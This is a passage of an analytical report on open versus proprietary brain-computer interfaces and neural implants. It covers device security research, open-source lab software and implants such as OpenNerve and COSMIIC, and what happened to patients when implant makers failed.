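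Cooperation still matters when decoding language from brain scans. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) recovered the gist of stories from scans of three volunteers, after training a decoder on about 16 hours of scans from each. A decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance, and volunteers could defeat their own decoder by silently thinking of something else.

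In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with electrodes implanted in the motor cortex. The researchers could sometimes decode numbers that participants were counting silently, even though no one had told them to use inner speech. They also tested a safeguard that kept the decoder locked until the user imagined an unusual phrase, which the system recognised more than 98% of the time. A maker could include this lock in an open or a closed device, but published code would let outsiders check that the lock stopped the decoding rather than just hiding the text.

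### Attacks on headsets and stimulators

In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Martinovic, Davies and colleagues (2012) used a cheap commercial EEG headset to try to infer private facts about roughly 30 students, such as their banks, PIN digits and home areas. The signals reduced the uncertainty about these facts by about 15% to 40% compared with guessing. This could help a thief who collected signals from many people, though it falls well short of reading a PIN from someone's mind.

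The headset was proprietary, but the risk came from giving outside apps access to its signals. This complicates the case for giving every user raw data, since an app that receives the data on a user's behalf can misuse them. A maker could let users download their own recordings but send most apps only the commands they need, such as a click for a game, instead of the whole EEG.

In *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators*, Marin, Singelée and colleagues (2018) examined a widely used commercial stimulator from a leading manufacturer. Its wireless protocol was secret, but this did not protect the badly designed system. The researchers worked out the protocol without the manufacturer's help and found that messages were not encrypted and that the device did not check who had sent them. In laboratory tests on a device outside the body, they showed that an attacker at close range could threaten a patient's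 safety and privacy.

The researchers proposed a more secure design, but only the maker could put it into patients' devices. The clearest case of flaws being published and then fixed involves pacemakers. In August 2016, a security company and an investment firm that was betting against the manufacturer's shares announced flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott later bought. A year later, the FDA approved new firmware for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, and patients had to visit a clinic to get it. The FDA knew of no patients harmed by an attacker.

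The repair was also risky. Based on earlier updates, the FDA put the chance of a complete loss of function at 0.003%, or about 14 people if everyone had accepted the update, so some doctors and patients could reasonably have decided to wait. Publicity got the flaws fixed, but it also warned potential attackers a year before most patients could be protected, and it let some people profit from the alarm.

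### Scrutiny or secrecy

Advocates of openness rely on Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. The stimulator did not meet this standard. Designers who expect strangers to read their code have a good reason to use proper encryption from the start, and hospitals can ask their own experts to check open code for flaws before buying a device.

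Their opponents reply that an implant is harder to repair than a web browser. Programmers can fix a browser overnight, but an implant runs on a tiny battery and may need a clinic visit for each update. The opponents also argue that publishing an implant's firmware saves an attacker weeks of work, and that if several makers use the same open code, one flaw may expose all their patients at once.

Both sides agree that more people will find flaws in published code, but they disagree about who will find them first. If friendly reviewers find a particular flaw at a rate *f* and attackers at a rate *a*, the chance that an attacker finds it first is *a* / (*a* + *f*). With illustrative yearly rates of 10% for reviewers and 5% for attackers, the chance for a closed device is 33%. If publication doubles the attackers' rate and raises the reviewers' rate to 40%, the chance falls to 20%. If the attackers'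 rate doubles but hardly anyone reviews the code, so that the reviewers' rate rises only to 12%, the chance rises to 45%.

Publishing code without paying reviewers could therefore make a small company's implant less safe. The risk also depends on how long patients wait for a repair, because finding a flaw doesn't protect them until the new firmware is installed. A sensible maker would pay for an independent review before surgery begins, let researchers report flaws privately, and publish the details once most patients have the fix. It could do this with open or closed code, but open code would let outsiders confirm that the fix worked.

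The attack studies tested commercial devices with secret designs. Researchers had few open implants to attack, so finding more flaws in closed ones doesn't show that closed ones are less secure. A fair test would compare two stimulators with the same hardware, functions and security budget, only one of which had published firmware. Testers would spend equal time attacking each on a bench, and researchers would record how many serious flaws they found and how quickly the makers fixed them. A cheaper test would use a single device and give its source code to half the testers. This would measure how much the code helps an attacker, but not whether volunteers would still be reviewing the code ten years after the last patient had surgery.

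## Open systems in use

Some open BCI software has lasted more than ten years, mostly because institutions pay people to maintain it. Open implants are much newer, and few have reached patients.

### Laboratory software

A BCI laboratory needs software that collects signals from an amplifier, processes them within milliseconds and matches them to what the participant saw or did. BCI2000 does all three, and the National Center for Adaptive Neurotechnologies, a US research centre with NIH funding, maintains it and distributes it for free. OpenViBE, which came out of the French computing institute Inria, does a similar job and lets people assemble an experiment by connecting boxes on a screen. Lab Streaming Layer, first written at the University of California, San Diego, is a narrower tool that puts data from devices with separate clocks, such as an EEG amplifier and an eye tracker, on a common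 timeline.

Lampert and colleagues list the licences and supported hardware of these and similar programs:

| Program | Licence | Hardware it works with |
|---|---|---|
| BCI2000 | GNU GPL | more than 50 systems |
| OpenViBE | AGPL, a stricter copyleft licence | more than 20 systems |
| Lab Streaming Layer | MIT | more than 90 systems, through community plug-ins |
| Dareplane | MIT | anything that works with Lab Streaming Layer |
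| NeuroPype | commercial, with a free academic edition | anything that works with Lab Streaming Layer |

The number of systems a program supports shows how easily a laboratory could adopt it, but not how many have. Lampert and colleagues say that BCI2000 stands out for its broad adoption, though one of them, Gerwin Schalk, led its development. They also say that researchers often label recordings in a private shorthand, and that the whole dataset can become unusable when the person who understands it leaves. BCI2000 helps by saving the details of the experiment along with the signals. For most laboratories, this is probably more useful than the right to read the source code.

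NeuroPype, a commercial product, connects to hardware through Lab Streaming Layer, so this free software has helped a company as well as universities.

BrainFlow, a free library with an MIT licence, lets programmers use the same commands for boards and headsets from many makers. People who write their own software can therefore switch from an OpenBCI board to a rival's headset and keep most of their program. But BrainFlow can't make a company release raw data, and an update to a closed headset may break the connection until someone repairs it.

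BCI2000 also works with an implant, CorTec's Brain Interchange. Researchers have tested the combination in dogs, making daily recordings and, about a year after surgery, studying how the animals' brains responded to sights and social contact. They eventually want people with ALS to use it at home, first alongside devices such as eye trackers and later instead of them. IVAM's *Second Human Implantation of CorTec’s Brain-Computer Interface Completed* (2026) reports that surgeons in Seattle placed the implant in a second person that February, as part of a study of stroke recovery. Lampert and colleagues call the combination of BCI2000 and Brain Interchange an open-source ecosystem, but the implant belongs to CorTec. If CorTec stopped making it, researchers could adapt BCI2000 to another implant, but they would first need to find a maker willing to let them.

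### OpenBCI and Galea

OpenBCI raised more than $200,000 in its first Kickstarter campaign, which ended in early 2014, and now sells hardware to researchers, companies and hobbyists. It has published the designs of its early boards, so anyone can have one made. Most customers presumably prefer to buy a tested board rather than solder their own, which lets the company earn money from a design it gives away.

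OpenBCI's later and much more expensive headset, Galea, combines EEG with sensors for the muscles, eyes, heart and skin, and works with a virtual-reality display. OpenBCI has not published Galea's hardware design as it did with the early boards, though buyers get the raw data and can read it through BrainFlow. Its caution is understandable, because a copied Galea could cost it the return on years of engineering, far more than the one fairly cheap sale it loses when someone copies an eight-channel board. Even the best-known open BCI company therefore keeps its most valuable hardware less open than its data and connections.

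### NeuroSkill

In *NeuroSkill™*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2026) describe a program from MIT that gives an AI agent information about its user's mental state. They released it partly because they did not want BCI innovation to end up "in the hands of a few".

A headset sends its signals to the user's computer, where a model called ZUNA turns short stretches of brain activity into lists of numbers. Similar activity should produce similar lists. The user labels moments with words such as "working" or "tired". When the user later writes to the agent, the program can look for earlier moments with similar signals and pass their labels to a language model, which uses them to choose a reply or suggest a break. By default, everything runs on the user's computer.

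The code has a copyleft licence, GPLv3. The agent's instruction files have a different licence, AI100, which forbids using them to build systems designed to harm humans. By the usual definition, a licence that forbids particular uses isn't open source, so only the code qualifies. Kosmyna and Hauptmann promise not to license the system for surveillance or warfare, but the GPL already lets anyone use the code, including police forces and armies. They also object to parents using the system to control a student, though a parent with some programming skill could adapt it for that.

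NeuroSkill still relies on other companies. Users need a headset, such as a Muse or an OpenBCI board, and Muse's hardware is proprietary. If they connect the agent to a commercial language model, information about their mental state may go to the model provider's servers.

The program has attracted some early outside interest. Ecosyste.ms' *NeuroSkill™*, a catalogue entry from about June 2026, lists 67 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 17 forks (copies that people can modify). Nous Research's *Neuroskill Bci* documents an optional add-on that connects the program to another company's AI agent. This is a respectable start for software only a few months old, but it doesn't show that the program works. Kosmyna and Hauptmann report no study with users, so their paper doesn't show whether the agent judges someone's mood correctly or whether knowing the mood improves its replies. They acknowledge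 that headset signals are noisy and that models trained on hospital patients may do worse with healthy people. Comparing a minute or two of data can take up to 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than most home computers have.

### OpenMind and the Summit RC+S

OpenMind is a set of open programs for adaptive stimulation with commercial brain implants. According to Fleeting and colleagues, the NIH's BRAIN Initiative funded it. The devices it worked with included Medtronic's Summit RC+S, an experimental stimulator with 16 contacts and four sensing channels. Researchers used the Summit to study Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and psychiatric disorders.

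This let university teams test new algorithms in patients without first developing an implant. But the teams needed Medtronic's cooperation at every stage. Medtronic made the implants and decided which researchers could have them. OpenMind's programs communicated with the Summit through a software kit that Medtronic owned, and a team asking the FDA for permission to run a trial would normally need the maker's safety data. Medtronic then discontinued the Summit. Anyone can still improve the code, but a team planning a new trial has to find another company's implant to run it on and get that company's permission.

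Medtronic kept much of the benefit. Lampert and colleagues report that knowledge from the Summit contributed to BrainSense, the sensing technology in the company's commercial stimulators. Doctors have been able to offer adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease in ordinary practice since January 2025. In an early study of eight patients, six stayed on it, although adjusting the settings took seven sessions on average. Research that taxpayers helped to fund has therefore probably reached more patients through a closed product than it would have through OpenMind alone.

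Alex Baldwin, who works on OpenNerve at the University of Southern California (USC), told Harrison for *Could Open-Source Medical Devices Transform Healthcare?* (2025) that companies usually restrict how researchers can modify established devices in clinical trials. He accepts that this protects patients, but says it also limits which new therapies anyone can develop.

### OpenNerve and COSMIIC

The NIH has also tried to reduce this dependence by paying for open implants. It funded OpenNerve at USC and a sister project in Cleveland, COSMIIC, through the SPARC programme. Baldwin told Drmay (2025), in *Healthware Highlights*, that the NIH had insisted on an open design before his centre existed.

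OpenNerve is a pulse generator with wires that lead to nerves outside the brain. Its targets include the vagus nerve, which helps control the heart and other organs, and the nerves that control the bladder and bowel. It can stimulate on eight channels, sense on eight more, and communicate with a phone by Bluetooth. A BCI maker could reuse OpenNerve's power supply, radio and regulatory documents, but would still need a decoder and electrodes for the brain.

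The NIH-funded centre behind OpenNerve has a budget of $11.5 million, about a fifth of the average cost of developing a high-risk device. It can't just publish the files and leave the rest to volunteers because, as Baldwin explains, nobody can reproduce a medical device from code and a circuit diagram alone. The centre's website, CARSS, says a partner company, Med-Ally, makes the pulse generator and clinical leads in a certified facility.

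In November 2024, SPARC's *Accelerating bioelectronic medicine with open source medical devices* described OpenNerve as ready for animal research and "soon" for human research. Two years later, nobody seems to have announced implanting it in a person. A grant summary from NIH RePORTER describes tests in large animals, using stimulation to treat chronic constipation. Such a delay is to be expected for an implant of this class, and it shows that much work remains after a design is made public.

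Anyone who uses the files also takes on the legal risk. Ecosyste.ms' *opennerve-implantable-pulse-generator* reproduces the project's terms, which require users to indemnify USC and its partners forever against claims for injury or death. This is a sensible precaution for a university, but it leaves a start-up responsible for mistakes in a design it did not write. Even small details need checking. The project's notes give each battery's capacity as 400 milliamp-hours, while Patel and colleagues give 200. The two figures may be for different versions, but a company would have to find out before putting either version in a patient.

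The catalogue entry, last updated around August 2025, shows one star, no forks and no formal releases. This is weak evidence that people weren't interested, because the files had not been public for long and researchers can download a design without leaving a public record.

The Open Source Hardware Association (OSHWA, 2025) traces COSMIIC back to closed implants that engineers in Cleveland began designing in the 1960s. OSHWA certified the system as open hardware on 1 September 2026. The certificate, *COSMIIC System* (2026), covers the implant's hardware and firmware as well as its test and regulatory documents. It also records that people have used the system in trials under FDA exemptions for experimental devices. The work took a lot of public money. NIH RePORTER's *Cleveland Open Source Modular Implant Innovators Community (COSMIIC)* lists $5.5 million for 2024 alone.

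A team led by Nathan Makowski was the first to adapt COSMIIC for a new use, according to the Cleveland FES Center, where engineers developed much of the technology. The team's study aims to help people with partial spinal cord injuries stand and walk, and has $3.9 million from the US Department of Defense over four years. The team got the FDA's permission for an early trial by referring to COSMIIC's existing exemption, which reduced the testing and paperwork.

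This is the best evidence so far that open regulatory documents save work. However, Makowski's team works in Cleveland with institutions that helped create COSMIIC, and Patel and colleagues cite Makowski's own work when they describe the system's design. A team in another country, with nobody nearby who knew the system, would be a much better test. As of September 2026, that team would also find the wireless link, the 64-channel module and the motion and temperature sensors still in development.

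Even if outsiders adopt these designs, their patients may get closed devices. Baldwin expects other groups to turn OpenNerve into proprietary products and says he would be happy with that, because it would bring treatments to more people. Those patients could benefit from the cheaper development but be unable to see the code in their own implants.

### The 128-channel wireless implant

In *Implications for a Wireless, External Device System to Study Electrocorticography* (2017), Rotermund, Pistor and colleagues, a university team in Bremen, published a wireless brain implant design for others to reuse. They included circuit diagrams, board layouts, firmware and software, and anyone could build the design from commercial parts. The implant has 128 gold electrodes that rest on the brain's surface, and a coil supplies its power instead of a battery.

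The team tested a prototype that had one of the eight planned amplifier chips and recorded from only 16 channels. The circuit needs lines and gaps 50 micrometres wide, and most of the flexible boards arrived with faults such as short circuits. The team repaired some by hand.

The full 128-channel version would also have exceeded the radio's limit of 515 kilobits a second. At 1,000 samples a second and 10 bits a sample, 16 channels produce 160 kilobits a second, but 128 would produce 1,280. The implant would have had to reduce the data by about 60%, by discarding some of it or compressing it.

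The power link worked over only about 5 millimetres, so the receiving coil had to sit outside the skull, with two wires running to the electronics underneath. Heat was less of a problem, because tests and a simulation suggested that the implant would warm the brain by much less than 1°C.

A more serious fault was that the brain signal almost vanished when the team disconnected a grounding wire that a wireless implant can't have. The power coil may have overwhelmed the amplifiers, or the long test cables may have acted as an antenna, but the project ended before the team could find the cause. The implant also had no coating that would survive for years in the body. Rotermund and colleagues concluded that it was not ready for use.

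Their files could save another group months of work, and their account of the faults might save even more. But the design depends on closed chips. The prototype used an undocumented feature of one company's amplifier, and the team had to write a second version of the firmware for a newer model. Someone would have to keep adapting the design as suppliers replaced their products, and publishing the files for free doesn't fund that work.

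### Apple's interface

Apple's 2025 interface for BCIs is open in a different way, because Apple both publishes and owns it. The interface lets an implant send commands to an iPhone, iPad or Vision Pro as a BCI rather than as a mouse. According to Synchron, the device can also tell the decoder what is on the screen. If the screen shows four buttons, the decoder only has to work out which of the four the user wants. In August 2025 Synchron showed a man with ALS controlling an iPad this way.

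Apple has put a BCI connection into every recent iPhone, which no volunteer project could have done. Apple pays to maintain it, and several implant makers can use it without negotiating a separate design with each other. This could spread BCI capability faster than any open implant has so far.

But Apple decides what information its devices share and when the protocol changes. If the maintainers of Lab Streaming Layer made a bad decision, a laboratory could copy the code and continue with its own version, which an implant maker can't do with the iPhone's operating system. For now Apple has good reason to treat implant makers fairly, since every compatible implant makes its phones more useful. That could change if Apple sold a neural device of its own, such as the EEG earbuds it has patented. Implant makers would be wise to keep the ordinary mouse connection as a fallback, even if it works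 less well.

### Has openness spread capability?

Open systems have almost certainly helped laboratories. Small teams can run experiments with software they could not have written themselves, and they can combine equipment from dozens of makers. Companies would have supplied some of this software anyway, but they would probably have charged for it and had less reason to support competitors' equipment.

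There is much less evidence for implants. OpenMind helped researchers study patients, but only as long as a company supplied the device. COSMIIC has been used in people, but its first new application came from a group close to the project. OpenNerve is still working towards human trials, and the Bremen team stopped before testing its implant in an animal.

The NIH provided nearly all the money for OpenMind, for OpenNerve and for COSMIIC's conversion to open source. SPARC ended in 2025, although some projects continue under extensions. A few programmers can maintain laboratory software on small grants, but an implant also needs a certified factory, replacement parts and someone to answer the FDA's questions, so the loss of one funder matters much more. The Defense Department's award to Makowski is encouraging partly because it comes from a second source.

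Successful projects are also easier to find than abandoned ones. Suppose people start 40 open BCI projects and 10 survive. If a reviewer finds nine of the survivors but only six of the 30 that were abandoned, the survival rate will look like 60% when it is 25%. This bias is a realistic concern. Ellis Meng, who leads the centre behind OpenNerve, told Harrison that her team did not know what other open projects existed when it started. The team later reviewed open medical devices, and Baldwin says he wanted to highlight that some had succeeded. Many of those successes were simple devices, such as the stethoscopes and tourniquets that local engineers in Gaza and Ukraine have made from the Glia Project's designs. They show that open medical hardware can work, but they are of little use for estimating a brain implant's chances of success.

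This bias doesn't show that closed development works better, because failed companies are at least as hard to count and rarely publish their circuit diagrams or explain what went wrong. Funders could fix part of the problem by listing every open device they pay for and checking five years later whether anyone outside the original team has used it. For an implant, one independent group treating a patient would be much stronger evidence than a thousand stars on GitHub.

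## What happened to implant users when makers failed

When an implant's maker closes, users keep the hardware but may lose the software, spare parts and specialists that make it useful. In *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned*, Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues (2025) collected eight cases in which a company went bankrupt, shut down or stopped supporting its device. Four of these cases show what happened to the designs afterwards, and that the new owners usually did little for existing users.

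### Four companies and their users

Second Sight, an American company, made an implant that gave some blind people a rough sense of light and shape. A camera on a pair of glasses sent pictures to a small processor on the user's belt, which passed signals to electrodes on the retina. The company laid off most of its staff in 2020, when roughly 350 people had the implant. In 2022 it merged with Nano Precision Medical, a developer of drug implants, to form Vivani Medical. A Vivani subsidiary, Cortigent, took over the designs but focused on a newer brain implant. People with the retinal implant mostly had to rely on the glasses and processors they already had.

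More than 3,000 people received Algovita, Nuvectra's spinal cord stimulator for chronic pain. Nuvectra filed for bankruptcy on 12 November 2019, according to the trade blog Implantable Device. The following March, Cirtec (2020) announced that it had bought Nuvectra's intellectual property, including a complete design history file, the record of how engineers developed and tested the device. Cirtec develops implants for other companies and wanted to base its customers' products on the design. In 2021, according to Kouvas and colleagues, Cirtec stopped marketing the stimulator and made the proprietary information available to any company seeking approval for a similar one.

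None of the other seven cases came this close to opening a failed company's designs, but the offer probably helped manufacturers more than patients. A company that used the information to get its own stimulator approved had no duty to supply chargers for the failed company's device or to treat the people who had it.

Autonomic Technologies made an implant for cluster headaches, which cause severe pain on one side of the head. The company collapsed at the end of 2019, and more than 700 people and their doctors lost access to the proprietary software they needed to adjust the implant. Saver and Saver (2026) report in *Neural Implants* that users regained access only after another company, Realeve, bought the intellectual property and the FDA granted the device "breakthrough" status, which speeds up its review.

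The software may have come back too late for many users. *Help in a technological no-man's land* (Russo, 2025) reports that most users' implants stopped working long ago, leaving them in severe pain again. One exception is Markus Möllmann-Bohle, an electrical engineer who has kept his own device working with great effort.

NeuroVista tested an implant that warned people with epilepsy of coming seizures. The device met the trial's performance criteria in 11 of 15 participants. But investors worried about the risk and the continuing cost, and the company went bankrupt in 2013. Nobody had arranged to monitor the implants or replace their batteries, and participants were advised to have the devices removed.

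Rita Leggett, an Australian participant, badly wanted to keep her implant because it had helped her manage seizures that had disrupted her life for years. Her husband offered to buy it, but NeuroVista refused, partly because the device contained proprietary parts. Surgeons removed it against her wishes. She later said it was "like taking away that part of myself that made me complete". It is unclear who now has NeuroVista's designs.

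### What counts as abandonment, and how common it is

*Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment* (2024), by Okun, Marjenin and colleagues, proposed a standard definition. Under it, abandonment involves failing to do any of the following:

- give patients the basic information they need for consent
- take reasonable responsibility for medical, technical or financial support until the end of the device's labelled lifetime
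- deal with immediate needs that could make the device unsafe or ineffective

The work began after a Royal Society meeting on neural interfaces in September 2023. A search of the medical literature found 734 articles, but only seven dealt with abandonment. A group of physicians, scientists, ethicists and other interested people then added their own experience and agreed on a definition by February 2024. Because so few articles covered the subject, the definition depends heavily on the group's judgement.

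Users of Second Sight's and Autonomic's devices seem to fit this definition easily. NeuroVista's case is harder to classify because the group concluded that whether a failed trial counts depends on the circumstances. The labelled lifetime gives makers a clear limit, but it would also let a company stop supporting someone whose implant still worked after that period ended.

It is much harder to say how common abandonment is. Six of the eight companies that Kouvas and colleagues collected had about 4,350 users between them, more than two thirds of whom had Nuvectra's stimulator. A seventh, Stimwave, had thousands of users when it filed for bankruptcy in 2022. By comparison, Fleeting and colleagues estimate that surgeons have implanted at least 300,000 deep brain stimulators, and Saver and Saver put the number of cochlear implants at over a million.

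Dividing the first figure by the others would not give a meaningful rate, because Kouvas and colleagues chose notable failures and nobody has counted the small makers that survived or those that failed unnoticed. Their cases show that successful products get abandoned as well as failed experiments, but not how likely abandonment is for someone having surgery today. Kouvas is planning a more systematic study. Two members of the group have founded implant companies, which may help explain why they also warn against too much regulation.

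Evidence from clinical trials is a little better. Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access to Maintenance*, conclude that most participants are left with a deactivated implant. Yet in an international survey they cite, 88% of investigators had included a plan for post-trial access in their ethics board application, and 77% had included one in the consent form.

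These findings are compatible because a plan can promise very little. Consent forms often tell participants to ask their insurer for help and to pay the bill themselves if it refuses. Investigators who had made a plan may also have been more willing to answer the survey. Saver and Saver cite a review that found fewer than a fifth of published deep brain stimulation studies described how participants would leave the trial.

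### What US law requires

American law gives abandoned users little help. To win a negligence case, a patient usually has to show that a doctor departed from professional custom, and Saver and Saver find that the custom is to offer little support beyond the initial operation and device. A contract claim is hard to bring against the company that controls the device, because any promise of later support is usually in the consent form, which the participant signs with the research team and to which the company is not a party.

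The closest precedents are lawsuits over a Parkinson's drug that Amgen tested by delivering it through tubes into participants' brains. Amgen stopped the trials after disappointing results, and some participants who believed the drug was helping them sued to keep receiving it. They lost, partly because Amgen had made no direct promise to them. Foulkes and colleagues conclude that US courts have so far recognised no general right to experimental treatment. In one of these cases, the judges urged ethics boards to make clear to participants that they might not get the treatment after the trial. Saver and Saver think the same reasoning would probably apply to brain implants.

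Regulation gives implant users little protection when a maker fails. Federal research rules require investigators to disclose how long a study is expected to last, but barely cover what investigators owe participants afterwards. The FDA's rules don't clearly require it to consider, before approving an implant, whether users might later lose access to support. An ethics board can demand a support plan, but it can't enforce the plan by withdrawing approval once the trial is over. Even a patient with a strong legal claim might recover almost nothing from a bankrupt company.

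The two law articles disagree about whether implants need special rules. Foulkes and colleagues argue that they do, because users have had brain surgery, depend on a few specialist centres and may become sicker than they were before the trial if stimulation stops. Saver and Saver reply that the Amgen participants also had brain surgery and came to depend on their treatment. They fear that stricter rules for implants alone would push companies towards other products. Other patients do face similar losses, but that is a better reason to protect them too than to withhold protection from implant users. Saver and Saver would apply their main proposal, setting money aside for later support, to every technology with this risk.

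### Would published designs have helped?

NeuroVista's proprietary parts and Autonomic's locked software are good evidence that secrecy can make a company's failure worse for implant users, but published designs can solve only some of the problems that follow.

| What fails | Could published designs repair it? | What else the user would need |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Partly | A manufacturer and often a surgeon |
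| External part | Often | Someone to build and test a replacement |
| Firmware or programming software | Often | Signing keys, legal permission and testing |
| Implanted part | Rarely | Another operation |
| Surgeon's knowledge | Partly | Training and practice |
| Money | No | An insurer, a fund or a public payer |
| Liability | No | Someone willing to accept legal responsibility |

External parts are the most promising candidates for repair after a maker fails. If a processor like Second Sight's breaks, a technician with the circuit diagrams and software could repair it or build another without touching the electrodes in the eye. Möllmann-Bohle has shown that a skilled user can keep a device going without the company's help, but most users aren't electrical engineers and would need a repair service. A few hundred customers in several countries might not be enough to keep one in business.

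Autonomic's users already had working implants and needed software to adjust them. If the company had published that software and let others use it, doctors could probably have continued treatment during the months or years it took to find a new owner. Firmware is more difficult, because whoever took over would need the maker's signing key as well as the code. Kouvas and colleagues warn that abandoned devices stop getting security updates, and publishing the code would not solve this unless someone could install a fix.

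Replacing batteries depends more on common standards than on published drawings. Another manufacturer could have used NeuroVista's drawings to make a compatible battery, but it would have had to set up and test production for 15 people. If several companies used the same battery, a replacement would already be on sale. A delay in replacing the battery matters because Foulkes and colleagues report that when a deep brain stimulator's battery runs out, some people's symptoms return worse than before.

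Published designs help least with implanted parts, because downloading a file can't replace an electrode in someone's spine. Drawings might help a surgeon plan a removal, but Tu notes that removal can leave components behind. Kouvas and colleagues report that Neuralink's leadership thinks its electrodes may be removable in the first three months, before scar tissue forms around the threads.

Dealing with some faults also requires a company that can trace its products. While still in business, Nuvectra recalled some of its leads because a stiffening wire could stick out beyond the tip, according to an FDA record. No one could have used a published drawing to identify which patients had those leads.

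Surgeons can write down only part of what they know. Published manuals would help a new doctor find suitable settings, but would not replace experience with the operation. Companies also provide some of the everyday expertise. In *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships*, an interview study with 16 users of neural devices, participants described company representatives who programmed the device after surgery and helped with technical problems. Pacemaker users can find support more easily, because most hospitals with a cardiology department can provide it.

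Money is the biggest obstacle. Saver and Saver cite an estimate of $40,000 to replace an obsolete spinal cord stimulator. At that price, replacing the stimulators of 3,000 Nuvectra users would cost $120 million. Free designs might make spare parts cheaper, but they would not cover the cost of an operating theatre. The systematic review *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* describes trial participants who were willing to take out second mortgages to keep their implants.

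Outside repairs could make liability problems worse. After someone other than the maker repairs an implant, it is harder to tell whether an injury came from the original design or the repair. Terms like OpenNerve's leave that risk with whoever uses the files, so a small repair firm would need insurance before it could help anyone.

Openness would therefore probably have helped Autonomic's users most and Second Sight's users to some extent. It would have removed one of NeuroVista's reasons for refusing to sell Leggett her implant, but her family would still have needed someone to monitor it, replace the battery and accept the risk. These judgements can't be checked against a real case, because no open implant has lost its maker while hundreds of people were using it.

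For published designs to protect users, the maker needs to publish them, or deposit them with someone who will, well before it gets into trouble. Saver and Saver point out that companies like to keep their intellectual property free of other claims so that they can use it to restructure or repay creditors. A company running out of money therefore has a strong reason not to give away what may be its most valuable asset.

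### One lasting company or many fragile ones

Users could instead rely on a company large enough to survive. Suppose a large maker has a 1% chance of failing in any year and a small one has a 5% chance. Over the 15 years that someone might have an implant, the large maker would have a 14% chance of failing and the small one a 54% chance.

This comparison leaves out the chance that a large company drops a product without failing. If that chance is 3% each year, the chance that its users lose support within 15 years rises to about 46%. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that a small company's users could move to another maker if parts were compatible. If rivals could take on 80% of the users whose maker failed, only about 11% of small companies' users would be left without support. With that much compatibility, users of many fragile companies could be safer than users of one lasting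 company, but neural implants don't yet have it.

Large companies have a mixed record. St. Jude Medical sponsored BROADEN, a trial of deep brain stimulation for severe depression, and stopped it after a six-month review found no significant advantage over a control group. Forty-four participants who felt they had benefited asked to keep their implants. The company had agreed to pay for either removal or rechargeable batteries, which is more than NeuroVista's participants got, but not for maintenance or further operations, which some participants could not afford.

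Those participants may have been right about the benefit. Fleeting and colleagues describe a later analysis of 172 people who received stimulation in the brain region that BROADEN targeted. It found lasting improvement over five years. There was no control group for all five years, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the stimulation caused. Still, the finding is a good reason not to dismiss someone's experience because the six-month average was disappointing.

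NeuroPace, a small company with an epilepsy implant, did better for its trial participants in some ways. When it ran into financial trouble, hospitals and insurers refused to pay for the participants' continuing care. The company donated the devices, and doctors agreed to treat uninsured participants for free. NeuroPace survived, and a recent study of 324 of its patients found that seizures had fallen by a median of 82% after three years. However, participants' continued care had depended on the goodwill of individual doctors, and nobody having brain surgery should have to rely on that.

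A large company can also leave a market by passing its product to a weaker company. Nuvectra's stimulator began at Greatbatch, an established component manufacturer now called Integer. According to Implantable Device, Greatbatch bought the engineering firm CCC in 2014, and some of CCC's customers objected that Greatbatch sold a competing stimulator. Greatbatch then moved the stimulator business into a new company, Nuvectra. Integer is still in business, but that did not protect Nuvectra's patients.

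Patients choosing an implant today would still be wise to prefer a well-funded maker, because compatible replacements are rare. A large company can pay for support, but patients should also ask for a written commitment that it will.

### What users and the public want

Fleeting and colleagues report preliminary results from a nationally representative US survey in which 77% of respondents disagreed with making participants solely responsible for maintaining a beneficial implant after a trial. This figure is unrelated to the 77% of investigators who put a plan in their consent forms. Respondents could reject sole responsibility and still think participants should pay part of the cost. The result also doesn't show how much more people would pay in taxes or insurance premiums to support participants.

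The interviews on partnerships between companies and universities give a fuller picture of what users want. Fifteen of the 16 participants thought people should be able to keep using a beneficial device after a study, provided it caused no undue harm. They usually named several groups that should share responsibility for long-term care and maintenance:

| Who should share responsibility | Participants who said so |
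|---|---|
| Companies | 13 of 16 |
| Doctors and other healthcare providers | 13 of 16 |
| Patients themselves | 11 of 16 |
| Universities | 9 of 16 |
| Insurers | 6 of 16 |

Many expected companies to replace batteries and update software, and doctors to monitor side effects. This division is sensible, but it doesn't specify who pays when the company no longer exists.

Fifteen also viewed the partnerships positively, often because companies have money and factories that universities lack. But nine worried about conflicts of interest, such as a sponsor pushing for the result it wanted, and 11 wanted to know how their doctors, universities and device companies were connected. One man preferred a doctor who worked with several companies, because that doctor would be freer to report something negative about one of them.

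These numbers are little evidence of how common each view is, because they come from only 16 people, some of whom used wearable devices. *Consent in flux* gives some support for their concerns. It summarises a larger set of interviews, with 23 researchers and 21 patients, which found no clear standard for whether people should keep an implant or have it removed when a trial ends. It also cautions that most research of this kind comes from North America and Europe. People in China, where many of the newer implant makers are, may have different expectations of companies and the state.

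Nine of the 16 participants in the partnership study wanted to discuss long-term care early, ideally before they started using a device. A 32-year-old man with an experimental implant wondered what he would do if his doctor retired, the university programme closed or he moved to another city. He didn't know who else would understand what was in his body.

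## Precedents from platforms and medical devices

People with cochlear implants seldom have that worry. Many hospitals know the device, and the largest maker has been in business since 1981. But users have to buy every new sound processor from the company that made their implant. People have also argued over what to open, and who decides, with insulin pumps, smartphones and the web. The outcomes depended a good deal on how hard it was for users to switch.

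| | What outsiders could use | What others kept control of | What leaving costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implants | Very little | The implant, the processor and the link between them | Another operation |
| Open-source insulin dosing | The dosing software | The pump and the glucose sensor | A new pump |
| Android and iOS | Android's core code | App stores and default apps | A new phone |
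| Web and wearable standards | A published privacy signal | Websites and data formats | A click, or a new wristband |

### Cochlear implants

A cochlear implant bypasses the damaged parts of the inner ear. A processor worn on the head turns sound into instructions and sends them through the skin to the implant, which stimulates the auditory nerve. The makers have no common standard for this link, so a patient who chooses one company's implant will depend on that company's processors for decades.

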